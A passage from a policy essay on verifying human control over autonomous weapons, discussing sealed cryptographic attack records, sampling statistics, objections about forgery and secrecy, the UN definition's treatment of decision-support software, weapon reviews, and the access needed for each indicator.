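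Each record must contain something outsiders can't guess. If a record held only a date and one of 50 operators' names, an outsider could calculate the code for every combination and see which one matched. Hours of unpredictable video prevent this. The army could also prevent it by adding a long random number to each record and keeping that number secret until disclosure.

The codes also take up little space. Two SHA-256 codes for each of the 257,264 drone hits that Ukraine counted in October 2026 would fill about 16 megabytes, as much as a few photographs.

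### What a sample of records could measure

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to enforce a ban, but under a looser treaty the organisation could use the same records to estimate the delegated share. Suppose it examines 300 randomly chosen records and finds 15 in which the operator chose only a class of target or an area. The estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. If each record lasts two minutes, one person could watch all 300 in ten hours.

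Under a ban, the organisation would want to catch rare violations. If machines chose the target in 1% of the recorded attacks, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such attack about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A sample of 300 would work almost as well for a million attacks as for 10,000. These calculations assume that the army recorded every attack and that the recordings show what really happened.

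The records would cover some aspects of human control better than others. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study by the German Bundestag's research service, lists five criteria for effective control: informed understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring with a chance to step in, effective means of intervening, and clear responsibility. A log can record who was responsible, what they were watching and whether a command got through, but not whether they understood the software.

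Weapons that lose their data link are a special case in the study, and they would be one for the sealed records too. If a drone has terminal guidance, its recording might end when jamming cuts the link a kilometre from the target. The recording would show which vehicle the pilot had marked, but not whether the drone hit that vehicle or switched to another.

### The case for and against checking afterwards

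Altmann argues in the 2024 article that compliance could be checked after an attack, though not before it. Armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, the necessary software exists, and the extra cost would be small compared with the cost of the weapons. Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. The article is partly a response to the widespread view, expressed by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, that arms control of AI weapons is "currently technically unverifiable".

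The cost argument is weaker for cheap one-way drones than for large reusable ones, but it still holds, because the control station would do the calculations for drones that destroy themselves. Altmann also argued that a preventive ban looked feasible in 2024 because, apart from possible early models, armies did not yet have weapons that searched an area for targets. That argument is less convincing now. The Israeli Harpy already searched for radars, and Russia has since used drones in Ukraine that could probably choose an object to attack at a gas station.

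Sceptics could first object that the videos would reveal military secrets, because an operator's screen shows how good the sensors are, how crews search and what they fail to notice. The scheme delays disclosure until this information no longer matters to the fighting, normally for months and probably not much longer than a year. That might be enough for a short war, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, and a video from 2025 could still teach either side something useful in late 2026. A longer delay would protect more secrets but make the findings less useful. The organisation could reduce the problem by letting a few vetted examiners watch the videos on the army's own premises.

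Forgery is harder to deal with. The fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed a record since the army lodged its code, so the record could have been false from the start. An army could film a soldier pressing a button while software chose the targets, or have an AI generate the film. The exchange of codes between the station and the weapon makes this more difficult, because the army would need a convincing record at the time of the attack and could not invent one later when inspectors asked. Inspectors could also compare the number of attacks with the number of operators on duty. If 20 operators supposedly controlled 600 simultaneous attacks, the records would be suspect. Altmann mentions two warning signs, swarms that would need unrealistically many operators and reactions too fast for a person, but also says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

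An army might also keep no record of its most autonomous attacks. Random sampling can't detect this, because it draws only from recorded attacks. But the victims usually know when an attack took place, and could ask the organisation to find a code with a matching time. Altmann also suggests using witness statements and internet searches. A treaty could treat an unrecorded attack as a violation in itself, provided investigators could show whose drone it was. Wreckage would help them do so, although a drone that works properly leaves little.

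Governments may also stop cooperating just when the records matter most. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and left the CFE treaty later that year, both during its war in Ukraine. A refusal would at least be public, and the organisation would keep the codes it already had. If the government later produced its records, any altered ones would not match those codes. But a refusal wouldn't prove that machines chose the targets, and a government that expects to win may not care how it looks.

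The most serious objection for anyone measuring delegation is that the UN definition may not cover decision-support software. The text covers weapons that can attack without intervention by a human operating the system. If software proposes 1,000 targets and an officer approves each one, the weapons that strike them can remain outside the definition. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the definition might cover sensors and analytical software in a network, because it refers to components "operating together". The chair maintains that this phrase means the same as the narrower wording of earlier drafts. Even on Sari's reading, the software would have to be capable of contributing to an attack without human intervention, so software that only proposes targets for an officer to approve would probably still fall outside the definition.

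Sealed records could partly fill this gap. They would show whether a target was already marked when the operator first saw it, and how long the operator looked before approving. To cover earlier steps, a treaty would also have to require codes for the target file, including who or what first proposed the target. Even then, the records would not show how carefully the officer weighed the proposal.

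These objections limit what the scheme could prove, but it would still make systematic cheating laborious and leave a trail for later investigators. It would be much better at showing that a person marked a vehicle than at showing why.

### Steps short of a treaty

Governments could start with declarations. India has suggested that states use the expert group to discuss how they apply the agreed elements, and the voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed could serve the same purpose. A useful declaration would contain numbers, such as how many attacks in the past year used a search mode and the largest search area that crews set, because a statement that an army "maintains human control" would be compatible with almost any practice.

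The UN definition makes declarations somewhat easier to compare. It depends on whether a weapon can select and attack a target, so a government would find it harder to declare, as Britain did in 2017, that it had no fully autonomous weapons. But outsiders still couldn't check the declared figures.

Weapon reviews are another possible source of information. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. The expert group's text refers to such reviews, though Turkey, which isn't a party to the protocol, stressed that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

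The text no longer calls for a new review after a weapon has been modified, which is a large gap for weapons that change through software. A lawyer might approve a drone in January that recognises one type of tank, and in March engineers might update it to recognise people. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) argues that states should keep reviewing systems that have changed materially. It also finds that the text places few direct duties on manufacturers, who often write the updates. The United States and France both named reviews of modified systems as a subject for future work, so this gap may be easier to close than others.

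Reviews could be more useful if a state lodged a digital fingerprint of each software version that its lawyers approved, which would not reveal the software itself. If an investigator later recovered a readable copy of the software from a drone that failed to explode, comparing fingerprints would show whether it was an approved version. Encryption or damage would often prevent this check, and a match would not show which mode the crew had selected.

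For decision-support software, the simplest step is to label the output, as the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does with its notice for AI-generated products. An analyst who sees the notice knows to check the product differently. If staff copied the notice into the strike record, an army could also count the strikes that relied on AI-generated products.

A label would need to record what the software did as well as whether it was used. Suppose 900 of 1,000 target files carry an AI notice, but in 400 of them the software only translated a document or sharpened an image. Then 90% of files are labelled, but software proposed at most 500 targets, or 50%. Once every product involves some AI, the labelled share will reach 100% and stop showing any change, as the guided share of American bombs did. A short checklist would avoid this by recording whether the software found the target,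 ranked it, estimated civilian harm, or helped with something else.

Altmann suggests that states could also try the sealed records before any treaty, as a confidence-building measure. A trusted intermediary would hold the codes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was genuine. An army accused of letting a drone choose its own victims could then release the video and show that it had not been faked afterwards. Armies would probably release only the recordings that helped them, so the records could be used to test individual accusations but not to produce an unbiased estimate of the delegated share.

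### What each level of access would reveal

The indicators need different kinds of access. The table runs from what anyone can see to what armies guard most closely.

| Access | Indicators within reach | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources | Published rules on authority, a rough limit on how many units could select targets | Modes, origin of targets, quality of review |
| National declarations | Any indicator, as the government reports it | Whether the figures are true |
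| Inspections of bases and exercises | Numbers and equipment of weapons, operators per weapon, planted errors that reviewers catch | Software loaded afterwards, behaviour in combat |
| Lodged codes alone | Number and timing of recorded attacks | Who chose the targets |
| Sampled attack records | Delegated share, search area and duration, time available for a veto | Unrecorded attacks, most of what happened before the target reached the screen |
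| Target files and software logs | Software-proposed share, staff time per target | Whether reviewers thought about what they approved |

Inspections are valuable even though a military can change its software afterward, because no other level of access gives outsiders direct evidence about the quality of review. An observer at an exercise can't tell what a drone will do in a war, but can plant errors and watch whether reviewers catch them. The exercise need not expose any real target.

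A rule about target types would also be easier to check than a general rule about human control. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people, but the 2026 text has no such ban. If investigators recovered a drone whose code listed "person" among the objects to attack, they would have strong evidence of a violation even if they didn't know who launched it or what orders the crew had.

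Traceability would be the most useful deleted requirement for the drafters to restore. Governments could agree now to keep attack records and target files, and argue until 2028 about who may read them. If they settle access first, the records of all attacks before that agreement may no longer exist.
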